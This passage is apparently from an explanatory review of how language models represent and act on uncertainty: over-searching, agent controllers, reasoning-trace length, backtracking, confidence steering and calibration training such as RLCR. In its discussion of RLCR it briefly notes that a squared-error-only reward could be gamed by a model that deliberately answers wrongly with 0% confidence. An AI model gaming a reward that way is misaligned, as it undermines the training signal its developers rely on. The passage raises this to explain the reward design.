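If the first source supports 1890, a second, independent and equally reliable source is worth nothing, because disagreement would only bring the credence back to 0.6 and the answer would stay the same. If the first source gives the other date, the credence in 1890 should fall to 0.14. A second source could then change the answer, and is worth about 0.4 points. A model that updates on what it finds should search again more often after disagreement than after agreement, and rarely in either case if each search deducts 1 point.

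Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how often models search for longer than necessary. They took questions that six models had handled correctly, cut each series of searches short, and found the smallest number of searches that still led to a correct response. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question, 70.5% more than the 0.36 they needed.

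Some of the extra searches may be reasonable. If a model is only 60% confident when it first reaches the correct answer, it has reason to check. An experimenter would have to measure the model's confidence after each search result to find out whether remaining uncertainty led to the extra searches.

Half of the questions in Xie and colleagues' test were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the average accuracy of nine models on the answerable questions rose by about 13 points, but the average rate at which they correctly declined the unanswerable ones fell by about 6 points. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. The average fall for the other eight was about 2.5 points.

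The documents the models retrieved seemed to affect their answers. The models declined to answer unanswerable questions only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents they retrieved appeared to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. But questions for which a search returns such clear warnings may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding documents with warnings to the collection raised the rate of declining by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom returned them. Putting a chosen document directly into the results would better test whether the models update on what they retrieve.

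A model should be less willing to search an unreliable source. Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages and found that the cost per correct response rose 3.6 times. They attribute this to additional searching, although their measure also counts the length of the retrieved text. Searching again after a useless result can be sensible when the model is unsure, but not if it has learned that the source rarely helps. Zhang and colleagues note that most methods that use uncertainty to control tool calls decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns.

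### When a separate controller decides

An outside program can also decide when an agent should look for information. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built one, SURE-Act, for agents based on Qwen3 models, which they left unchanged. At each step, it chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search, make a reversible change or an irreversible one. ToolSandbox, the environment they used, has no separate option for escalating to a human.

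To train the controller, Liu and colleagues saved the environment at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each available action for one turn, and let it finish the task by itself. They scored each outcome as

success − interaction cost − critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The controller learned to predict these outcomes from the text of the last twelve turns. After it proposes the same action three times in a row, it returns control to the agent for the rest of the task.

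On new kinds of task, the controller raised the agents' average scores by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Liu and colleagues allowed for similarities between tasks, the 95% confidence interval included zero for two of the three agents. They reported no such interval for the third. Critical errors also became more common in the evaluations for which they reported them. Without the rule for returning control, the controller made the agents perform worse.

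These gains are weak evidence about the agents' own use of uncertainty. They suggest that the agents could make some decisions better, but an agent can choose badly out of habit or because it misunderstands a tool. The controller also reads the conversation, not the agent's confidence, so it could improve the agent's choices without drawing on the agent's own uncertainty. In one comparison, the controller raised scores by 0.028, while a schedule that imposed one fixed action about as often raised them by 0.008. However, Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for this difference, so it isn't clear how much the controller's choice of action mattered.

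The controller didn't respond correctly to the source of missing information either. Liu and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent could look up the missing fact in the environment. In the other, only the user knew it, so the agent had to ask. The controller preferred looking it up in both versions of every pair.

Controllers that read an agent's activations are more informative. When Cheng and colleagues' probe improved a model's decisions, it used information from inside that model. Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators, which predicted need more accurately than most open models' own statements. But following the estimators didn't always help. Mistral's score on hard arithmetic word problems fell from 0.51 to 0.43 when the estimator made it use a calculator more often.

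The most direct evidence would come from a controller whose only input was the agent's own confidence. If the controller improved the agent's decisions, the agent must have had useful confidence that it wasn't acting on. Liu and colleagues tested rules of this kind on their saved decision points. The best rule based on stated confidence and costs scored only 0.002 higher than always taking the same action, whichever was best overall. Perfect choices would have scored 0.11 higher. Either stated confidence contained little information about which action was best, or the rule used it badly.

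## Testing thinking length and backtracking in reasoning models

A reasoning model can also act on its uncertainty within its trace, the reasoning it writes before it answers. It can think for longer or backtrack, that is, question or abandon a step or answer it has proposed.

Long traces full of backtracking look like signs of uncertainty, but that impression combines three claims:

- An observer can infer uncertainty from the length of a trace.
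- The model thinks for longer because it is uncertain.
- The extra thinking reduces the uncertainty.

Inferring uncertainty from the length of a reasoning trace requires only a correlation, such as longer traces ending in wrong answers more often. Showing that uncertainty makes a model think longer requires changing the model's confidence while keeping the problem the same. Showing that thinking reduces uncertainty requires changing the amount of thinking and measuring the resulting confidence.

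The length of a reasoning trace can predict mistakes even if the model is never unsure. Suppose a model adds up lists of numbers and gets each addition right 99% of the time. It will get about 95% of lists with 5 additions right but only 82% of lists with 20, and its traces for the longer lists will be about four times as long. The model writes more for the lists it is more likely to get wrong, but only because those lists require more additions.

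### Predicting mistakes from length

Devic and colleagues proposed using length in this way in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025). According to Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Devic and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text. They concluded that reasoning training makes length informative.

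Althoubi challenges that conclusion with an experiment in which eight open models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. Four wrote reasoning traces and four didn't. Two sizes of Qwen3 appeared in both groups, because users can switch off its thinking mode. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended maths problems, output length predicted correctness as well without reasoning traces (an average AUROC of 0.878) as with them (0.872). The highest figure came from Gemma 3 27B, which according to Althoubi had no reasoning training. The Qwen3 models had this training even when their thinking mode was off, so only the two Gemma models provide evidence that length can be informative without reasoning training.

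Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the answers. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, which Devic and colleagues mostly used. Harder maths problems need longer solutions, so length may reflect difficulty there, as it does with the lists of numbers.

Length was also the signal that transferred worst to new datasets. Its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four sets of problems than on MATH-500, and it fell for every model. Two of those four sets were multiple choice, so the change of format may explain part of the drop.

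Other uncertainty measures could just be reflecting length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) checked this in *U-Space* with three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Length predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.69, which fell to 0.52 when they compared only traces of similar length. That fall was inevitable because little variation in length remained. But the AUROC for the average entropy of the models' next-token probabilities fell by only 0.015 in the same comparison, so entropy contains information about mistakes that length doesn't.

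### Making a trace longer without adding information

The length of a reasoning trace can also change an uncertainty measure while the answer stays the same. Braun and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 31B model 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and first recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), followed by the same answer. At every length, they checked that the model still favoured that answer.

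Measures that add up uncertainty over all tokens rose as the trace got longer, while most measures that average it fell. Suppose a trace of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, and a researcher adds 900 tokens of counting with an average entropy of 0.05. The total rises from 50 to 95, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.095. The researcher would conclude from the total that the model had become less certain, and from the average that it had become much more certain, although it had learned nothing about the question.

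A fall in average entropy over a long trace is therefore poor evidence that thinking has reduced the model's uncertainty. Measures that Braun and colleagues took at a single point were much more stable. The probability of the first token the model generated hardly changed, and a measure based on its activations at the end of the trace changed a little and then levelled off. However, Gemma must have had little uncertainty about the colour of snow, so the experiment doesn't show how padding affects an answer the model is unsure of.

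### When more thinking is worthwhile

As with a search, more thinking is worthwhile only if the expected gain is greater than the penalty, so low confidence isn't always a good reason to think for longer. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and every 1,000 tokens of thinking deducts half a point. A model that is 60% confident and expects another 1,000 tokens to raise its chance of being right to 70% should continue, because the expected gain is 1 point. A model that is 30% confident about the date of the Forth Bridge and can't recall anything more about it should stop.

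*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) uses this rule to separate two abilities. Difficulty registration is sensitivity to how hard a problem is, and deliberation allocation is how an agent distributes further effort after encountering difficulty. Earlier work found that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer. That is evidence of registration, but people and models could both spend longer on the same problems and still differ completely in when they give up.

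Wang reanalysed public data from people and six open reasoning models. The main comparison used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver edits a grid. Puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer reasoning traces from the models, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

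The pattern was similar for questions of physical and social intuition, although the difference for people could have been due to chance. On a set of relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on these problems, so that result is uncertain.

These findings don't establish why the models continued. Wang had no measure of their confidence, and each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the failed and successful traces being compared came from different models. The models may have continued because they were unsure, because they took a route that needed more text, or because training had rewarded long output. The content of the traces is also inconclusive. At similar lengths, failed traces contained more hedging than successful ones on the visual puzzles, which suggests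 doubt, but more repetition on the relational problems, which looks more like being stuck.

### Detecting backtracking

Backtracking is a better test than length because it happens at identifiable points, where an experimenter can measure the model's confidence just before it carries on or stops. The experimenter first has to find those points. To detect backtracking, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had GPT-4o mark it in 300 traces and also calculated the share of words in a trace that were "wait" or "hmm". After comparing both methods with human judgements, they considered the word-based method good enough for their purposes.

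Counting such words can mismeasure backtracking, because "wait" may introduce a check that confirms the answer, and a model can abandon an approach without using the word, for example by writing "Alternatively, I could try". A raw count also increases with the length of the trace. Althoubi found that the number of hedging words, including "wait" and "perhaps", predicted whether Qwen3-8B was right on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.81. After he controlled for length, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Ward and colleagues' measure is less affected by length because it divides by the number of words.

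*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* looks instead at answer proposals, sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is 12" isn't. The researchers used a language model to find the proposals, and its precision against their own labels averaged 0.89. The reasoning model continued after every proposal except the last. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" followed at least half of these earlier proposals and at most about 2% of final ones. A keyword search could therefore miss as many as half of the places where a model proposed an answer and kept going. Searching for proposals, in turn, misses backtracking in the middle of a calculation.

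### Many proposals, one answer

The researchers applied this method to about 9,400 traces from three open 32-billion-parameter models answering maths, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Traces with only one answer | Average proposals in those traces | Average proposals in all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 88% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

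In the paper, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. These traces proposed it about six times on average, so the models typically repeated it about five times before they stopped. The paper's summary gives about eight proposals for these traces, but that is the average for all traces, including those in which the model changed its answer.

A check can be worthwhile even if it usually leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and the tokens used by each check subtract 0.2 points. If the first check corrects a mistake in one trace out of ten, it adds 1 point on average before that deduction, so the model should make it every time. But if the fifth check corrects a mistake in only one trace out of 200, it adds just 0.05 points, and a model that acted on its confidence should already have stopped.

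To test whether the models stop when their confidence is high, the researchers interrupted each trace after a proposal and had the model rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9. The rank correlation between this rating and stopping was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within traces. These figures are low, even allowing for the fact that most proposals aren't final, which would have kept the correlation below 0.6 even if the relationship were perfect. Some of the correlation within traces could also arise because ratings and the chance of stopping both tend to rise as a trace goes on.

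### Steering confidence at a proposal

The study's strongest evidence that confidence affects backtracking comes from activation steering. The researchers built a confidence direction from the difference in activations between proposals with high and low ratings. They recorded the activations at the end of the request for a rating, where the next token is a number, so the direction is unlikely to represent only a preference for the word "wait".

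The table shows two experiments. In one, the researchers steered only at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that a backtracking word came next. In the other, they steered every token after an earlier, non-final proposal and counted how many more proposals the model made.

| Model | Backtracking word, towards low confidence | Backtracking word, towards high confidence | Later proposals, towards low confidence | Later proposals, towards high confidence |
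|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +36 points | −22 points | +6.0 | −6.2 |
| Qwen 3 | +42 points | −22 points | +4.9 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | +40 points | −34 points | +3.3 | −4.4 |

On average, steering towards high confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by 2,511. As in Phase 3 of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the opposite effects make it unlikely that steering merely confused the models.

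The confidence direction also seems to be distinct from the decision to stop. The researchers built a second direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but, as described earlier, had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions were also almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

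It is less clear how much the models rely on the confidence signal when they are not being steered. The signal's strength at a proposal then correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence on the same proposals. The correlation was zero in DeepSeek R1 Distill, although in all three models a stronger signal went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whereas DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from another model's traces. The researchers suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the connection between confidence and stopping, which is still only a hypothesis because they studied just three models.

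### A representation older than the behaviour

Reasoning training may create backtracking by repurposing something the base model already represents. Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on the same traces and built a steering vector from each model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Those tokens are usually around the start of the previous sentence, so the vectors could capture whatever led to the backtracking.

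The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Both models therefore seem to have the representation, but only the reasoning model seems to use it to start backtracking.

If the representation were uncertainty, training would have taken a confidence signal the model wasn't using and given it part of the functional role of a credence. Ward and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish this. The direction was active throughout the traces, often where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. They think it is one of several triggers for backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the effect was much smaller than the vector's, so some backtracking may be a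 response to any disruption. The experiment covered one small model and didn't test whether the vector changed the model's confidence.

### Habit and settled answers

Repeated checking has two other possible explanations. The model may check out of habit, because training rewarded traces that contained checks regardless of how confident the model was. Or its answer may already be settled, so that the checks can't change it. Both could be true of the same trace, since habit would explain why the model backtracks, and a settled answer would mean that backtracking has no effect.

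One experiment in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* gives some support to the habit explanation. Adding a confident sentence after a proposal made the models more likely to end their reasoning within the next 128 tokens, but a neutral sentence had 39% to 67% as large an effect. Much of the effect therefore came from adding a sentence at that point, regardless of the confidence it expressed.

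Work on early stopping suggests that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends. The paper cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which probes could read the answer, or predict whether it would be right, while the model was still reasoning. A program can then end the trace once the probe is confident enough. If accuracy stays the same, the model was reasoning for longer than it needed to. But this isn't evidence that the model acts on its own confidence, because a program, not the model, ends the trace, as with the outside controllers for tool calls.

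Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used a model's uncertainty over its first 300 tokens to predict whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of up to 0.80. This is limited evidence that the models settle on an answer early. Uncertainty at the start may reflect how hard the problem is, which would predict mistakes even if the model hadn't yet settled on an answer. The five models were also small, and some weren't trained to write long traces, so 300 tokens may have covered most of a solution to a grade-school maths problem.

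Models also sometimes stop without being confident. In some traces, a model accepts an answer after remarking on how much time it has spent. A rule of stopping only at high confidence can't explain this, but weighing the expected gain from more thinking against the time it would take can. The remark could equally be a phrase the model learned in training.

Confidence and habit probably both influence when a model backtracks and when it stops. The steering results are hard to explain if backtracking has nothing to do with confidence. But confidence alone probably doesn't determine when a model stops, because stated confidence correlates only weakly with stopping.

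### Whether thinking reduces uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next token falls over a trace, and generally falls less in traces that end in a wrong answer. This fits the idea that successful thinking resolves doubt. But the end of a solution mostly repeats earlier results, so its tokens are easier to predict whether or not the model has become surer of its answer. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty about the final answer at each step. This measure could also fall simply because the answer had already appeared in the text.

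Althoubi came closer to an experiment by switching thinking on and off in both sizes of Qwen3 and testing them on five sets of problems. Without thinking, the models were wrong on most of their eight attempts at an average of 37% of problems. With thinking, this fell to 14%. Their answers to many problems therefore became more consistent and more accurate.

Their wrong answers also became more consistent. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match, and it was higher with thinking in all ten comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%. Suppose a model gives 1887, 1889 and 1892 as wrong dates for the Forth Bridge without thinking, but 1887 every time with thinking. Agreement across samples would rise, and someone using it to measure confidence would conclude that the model had become more confident, which might be true,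 but the extra confidence would be misplaced.

Althoubi also reports that log-probability confidence in the smaller Qwen3 predicted right answers with thinking off and wrong answers with thinking on. He suggests that, after a long trace, the probability of the answer token reflects how strongly the trace points to that answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. His explanation is plausible, but the result comes from the weight given to confidence in a formula that combined six signals. That weight can be negative because confidence overlaps with the other five signals, even if confidence predicts right answers by itself.

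Comparing some thinking with none doesn't show whether the last few thousand tokens help. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues forced models to keep thinking past their normal stopping point, and the models' answers became more varied and less accurate. Wang cites Vankov and colleagues, who found that raising the reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy on five of six tasks.

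Steering from the start of the trace has more mixed results. In the study of answer proposals, a weak push towards high confidence shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On a set of competition maths problems, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When the researchers steered only after the first 5,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, but traces were only 3% to 10% shorter. Some early thinking was therefore useful on hard problems, and the models could do without some of the later thinking.

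### A test to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test these explanations by running a model many times on the same problem and saving each trace at the point where the model first proposes an answer. The experimenter would then measure the model's confidence in that answer in one copy of the trace, and let the model continue in another copy to see whether it backtracks. Because the problem and the number of earlier proposals are the same in every trace, they can't explain a relationship between confidence and backtracking. Agreement across samples from the saved trace would be a poor measure of confidence, because the model would probably repeat the answer it had already written.

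The experimenter then changes the saved trace or the scoring. A model that responds to its uncertainty should react differently to the change than one that checks a fixed number of times out of habit.

| Change | Backtracks because it is unsure | Backtracks out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Add a calculation that supports the answer | Backtracks less | No change |
| Add a calculation that contradicts the answer | Backtracks more | No change |
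| Repeat the answer with no new evidence | No change | Backtracks less, because it has already repeated itself |
| Raise the penalty for a wrong answer | Backtracks more, mainly on doubtful answers | No change |

The experimenter should measure confidence again after each change. A model might become more confident just from rereading its own answer, and less backtracking would then fit either explanation. The added calculations should also avoid words such as "confirmed" or "wait", which could trigger a habit directly.

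To test whether the answer is already settled when the model first proposes it, the experimenter can end the thinking at that point in a random half of the copies and let the rest continue. If 70% of the answers are right in the half that stopped, the later checking improved accuracy if 78% are right in the other half, but not if 70% are. Wang proposes a broader version that would randomly assign different token limits to runs of the same model on the same problem and measure how the chance of a right answer changes with the limit.

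The two parts of the test are most informative together. Suppose that continuing raises accuracy from 40% to 60% when the model's confidence at the first proposal was low, but leaves it at 95% when confidence was high. A model that acts on its confidence should backtrack often when confidence is low and rarely when it is high. If it backtracks equally often in both cases, its confidence predicts when checking would help, but the model isn't using it to decide when to check.

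## Judging whether an unused or corrected number is the model's credence

Suppose a model says it is 95% confident that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. Over thousands of answers given with 95% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time, so the company that runs it replaces 95% with 70% before users see the answer. The model's credence could be 95%, 70%, or some other number, or it may have no credence at all.

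Whether the number is the model's credence depends on which of three views of credence is used. The dispositional view requires the number to fit how the model would act in a wide range of situations. Herrmann and Levinstein's representational view requires it to measure an internal state that meets their conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The third view counts stating a number as an action, so the report alone might be enough.

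### A stated number that predicts nothing else

In the simplest case, the model's stated confidence varies from question to question but doesn't predict whether it declines, searches or withdraws an answer. To rule out a false failure, the experimenter first has to check that the model takes these actions when the reason is obvious, and that the penalties put the threshold for acting within the range of confidence it states. If the stated confidence still doesn't predict these actions, then on the dispositional view it isn't the model's credence. The model may have a different credence that does fit its choices.

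The answer is less clear on the representational view. Some state inside the model produces the rating, and changing that state would change the text, so the model uses it for something. But use is a matter of degree, and a state that affects only confidence ratings would meet the requirement of use very weakly. The experimenter can test for wider use by steering the state and checking whether anything besides the rating changes.

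The report-as-action view is the most willing to count the number as the model's credence, but it also needs testing. The experimenter can change the rule for scoring reports, as described earlier. If the model changes its reports to suit the new rule, they depend on a credence even though it never declines a question. If it reports the same number under every rule, it may be acting on a credence and ignoring the score, or just producing a number. The test therefore works best on a model that responds to points in other tasks.

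### A correction that only the user sees

The company corrects the number after the model has answered, so the 70% can't affect the answer. On the report-as-action view, the 70% is the company's report, not the model's. On the other two views, it may or may not match the model's credence.

Whether the corrected number is the model's credence depends on why the model gave 95%. The model may be overconfident, with a credence of 0.95, in which case the correction replaces its credence with the frequency of right answers. Or it may have a credence of 0.70 and overstate it, perhaps because its training text rarely expresses doubt. The correction would then recover the credence. The company can't tell which is true from the correction alone, because it fitted the correction to whether answers were right, not to what the model did.

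The model's choices can help show which number is its credence. Suppose the raw number is 0.95, the corrected number is 0.70, and the model answers under the usual scoring with a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 80%. On average, answering is worth 0.75 points if the credence is 0.95 and −0.5 points if it is 0.70. The choice to answer therefore fits the raw number, and it fits the corrected number only if the model's own effective threshold is below 70%. A preference for answering worth more than half a point would lower the threshold that far.

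To check, the experimenter can offer the model a bet with the same payoffs that a ball drawn at random from an urn will be red, when 70% of the balls are red. If the model accepts, its effective threshold may be below 70%, and its decision to answer is consistent with either number. If it refuses the bet but answers the question, its credence in the answer is probably above 70%.

A more direct method is to let the model choose between earning a point if its answer is right and earning a point if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The experimenter then varies the share of red balls. A model with a credence of 0.70 should switch to the urn when more than 70% of the balls are red, and one with a credence of 0.95 only above 95%. Neither option involves a penalty, so an aversion to losing points wouldn't affect the choice, though a preference for answering questions still could.

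### Why ranking can't settle the scale

Many of the tests in earlier sections could not distinguish the two numbers, however many questions the experimenter used. Suppose the company corrects every confidence c with the rule

logit(c′) = k × logit(c),

where logit(c) is the log-odds of c, as before, and k is 0.288. This turns 95% into 70%. If the model's raw confidence on five answers is 95%, 92%, 85%, 75% and 65%, the corrected figures are 70%, 67%, 62%, 58% and 54%. The order is the same. The table shows how many of the five answers a model should give if its credences are the raw numbers or the corrected ones.

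| Penalty | Threshold | Answers given, raw credences | Answers given, corrected credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the experimenter knows only that the model answered the first three questions and declined the other two. Both sets of numbers predict this with an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on order. Yamin and colleagues' tests have the same limitation when there are two possible outcomes. Answers with the same raw number also have the same corrected number, so sufficiency holds for both sets or neither. If the model's choices shift in one direction as the raw number rises, they also do so as the corrected number rises.

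Fitting a curve to the model's decisions to answer can't show whether the raw number c or the corrected number c′ is its credence if the curve can adjust to either scale. If logit(c′) = k logit(c) and the log-odds of answering are α + β logit(c), they are also α + (β/k) logit(c′). The two curves make identical predictions, and the threshold of 80% on the raw scale becomes about 60% on the corrected one.

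Only choices at known payoffs are evidence of whether the model's credences are the raw or the corrected numbers. If the model gives three answers at a penalty of 4 and two at a penalty of 9, it is following the raw numbers. Someone could still attribute the corrected credences to it by assuming that it also prefers to answer, but this preference would have to be worth about 1 point at the first penalty and 2.5 at the second. Other corrections are harder to rule out. For example, dividing the odds of every answer by the same amount would look just like a change in how much the model minds losing points, so the experimenter would still need bets on known chances to tell the two apart.

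Smolin and Wilder's experiment includes both kinds of analysis. In the main one, every decision had its own α and β, so accurate predictions said little about scale. To predict choices under a new wording, they instead used

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where z is the inferred belief and τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, with the same α and β for all wordings. Here the belief and the threshold have to be on the same scale, apart from a constant shift. If someone shrank the beliefs with the rule above but left the thresholds alone, the predictions would get worse. For the most capable models, this stricter analysis still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in choices. Their stated probabilities, which set the scale of z, therefore seem to be close to the scale on which they act.

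### Why corrected confidence can predict choices better

Kumaran and colleagues found that corrected log-probability confidence predicted abstention better than the raw version did. The table gives the pseudo-R² for the second phase of their experiment, in which models could abstain freely. The controls are question difficulty, retrievable knowledge and wording.

| Model | Controls only | Controls and raw confidence | Controls and corrected confidence |
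|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 |

The researchers calculated the corrected number outside the models and never showed it to them, so this isn't evidence that the models used it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that the correction gives "a better external decoder" of the model's internal confidence.

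The arithmetic of the correction makes this plausible. For GPT-4o, the researchers divided the scores that the model converts into probabilities by 4.1. Suppose only two options are plausible, and the best one leads by 4.1 on one question and by 8.2 on another. The raw probabilities are almost the same, at 98.4% and 99.97%, while the corrected ones are 73% and 88%. If the model's tendency to abstain depends on the size of the lead, a regression will detect this much more easily with the corrected figures, even though the model computed neither 73% nor 88%.

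The improvement remained when the researchers standardised both measures, which rules out a simple difference in units. But standardising doesn't spread out numbers that are bunched near 100%. A better check would be to put the log-odds of the raw confidence into the regression or to fit a flexible curve. If the raw measure then did as well as the corrected one, the improvement would have come only from the shape of the scale.

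Some of the improvement may also come from a change in how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Kumaran and colleagues write that their correction preserves the ranking of confidence values, which is true of the options within one question, but the ranking of chosen answers across questions can change. Suppose that on question A the best option leads one rival by 2 and the other two by 20, and on question B it leads all three rivals by 3.2. Raw confidence is slightly higher on B, at 89% against 88%. After division by 4.1, it is 61% on A and 42% on B. The corrected measure gives more weight to the number of plausible rivals, and the model's choices may depend on that too.

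The fourth phase of the experiment, in which the prompt stated a threshold, gives more evidence about scale. A model that acted on the corrected number at face value would switch at a threshold of 80% when that number was 80%. Qwen switched at about 67%. Only DeepSeek came close to 80%, even though its raw probabilities were so extreme that the researchers had to divide its scores by 29.3. The state behind DeepSeek's choices may therefore be closer to the corrected number than to the raw one, but this is weak evidence because its choices were the least consistent.

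### Putting the corrected number in the prompt

The company could also tell the model, "Your answer has a 70% chance of being right," before the model decides whether to give it, so that the number can affect the choice. To test whether it does, the experimenter shows the model 70% in some runs and 95% in others, with the same answer and a penalty of 4. The model should decline at 70% and answer at 95%, but it may not. The small models Moon tested this way hardly responded to the number.

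Even a model that responds correctly may only be comparing two numbers in the prompt, which requires no belief about the bridge. The experimenter can test for this by adding evidence. Suppose there are two possible dates and a source that is right 90% of the time supports the model's answer. By the same calculation as for searches, a credence of 0.70 should rise to about 0.95. A model that had adopted 0.70 as its credence should now answer, whereas one that was comparing the printed figure with the threshold would still decline. The model that adopted 0.70 should also search more readily than a model that saw 95%, and its confidence in related claims should change. For example, it should be less sure that the bridge was open in 1891.

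If the model passes these tests, then on the dispositional view, the fact that 0.70 came from someone else is no reason to deny that it is the model's credence. People often adopt credences from doctors and weather forecasts. The representational view would also require checking that the number changed an internal confidence signal that affects other output. On the report-as-action view, this case provides little evidence, because a model that repeats "70%" may be copying it.

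However, the credence would belong to that conversation and not necessarily to the model in general. This isn't a defect, since Smolin and Wilder expect evidence in the context to give different instances of one model different beliefs. But if the company removed the number and the model went back to acting on 0.95, telling users that the model is 70% confident would be misleading.

### Training a model to state the number

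Developers can also train a model to state accurate confidence by itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q:

reward = Y − (q − Y)²,

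where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and is then p². A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 by stating 70% and about 0.43 by stating 95%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the squared-error term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

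The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

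These results bear on some of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The model's stated confidence became more accurate and more coherent, as its confidence in competing answers to a HotpotQA question usually added up to about 100%. Uniformity is limited, because on other datasets the total was often above 100% and the calibration error was much larger.

The main experiments don't test the use condition. The model gives its answer first, then analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, so the number can't have influenced the answer. Damani and colleagues do use the number when they sample several answers and weight each one's vote by its confidence, which beats a simple majority vote, but a program counts the votes rather than the model. The reward also includes no option to decline or search, so it doesn't directly teach the model to connect the number with those actions. *RL-ARC*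 (2026), a later method that also uses confidence stated during the reasoning, still rewards right answers and subtracts the squared error of the final confidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model can't be paid for accurate forecasts, but their objection doesn't apply to this training because the reward changes the model directly. Still, the training would favour accurate numbers whether they came from a state that guides the model's other behaviour or from a separate skill of predicting its own score. Keeling and Street accordingly distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a calibrated probability, since engineers can get a model to give calibrated probabilities that don't reflect any credence.

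### Whether the training transfers

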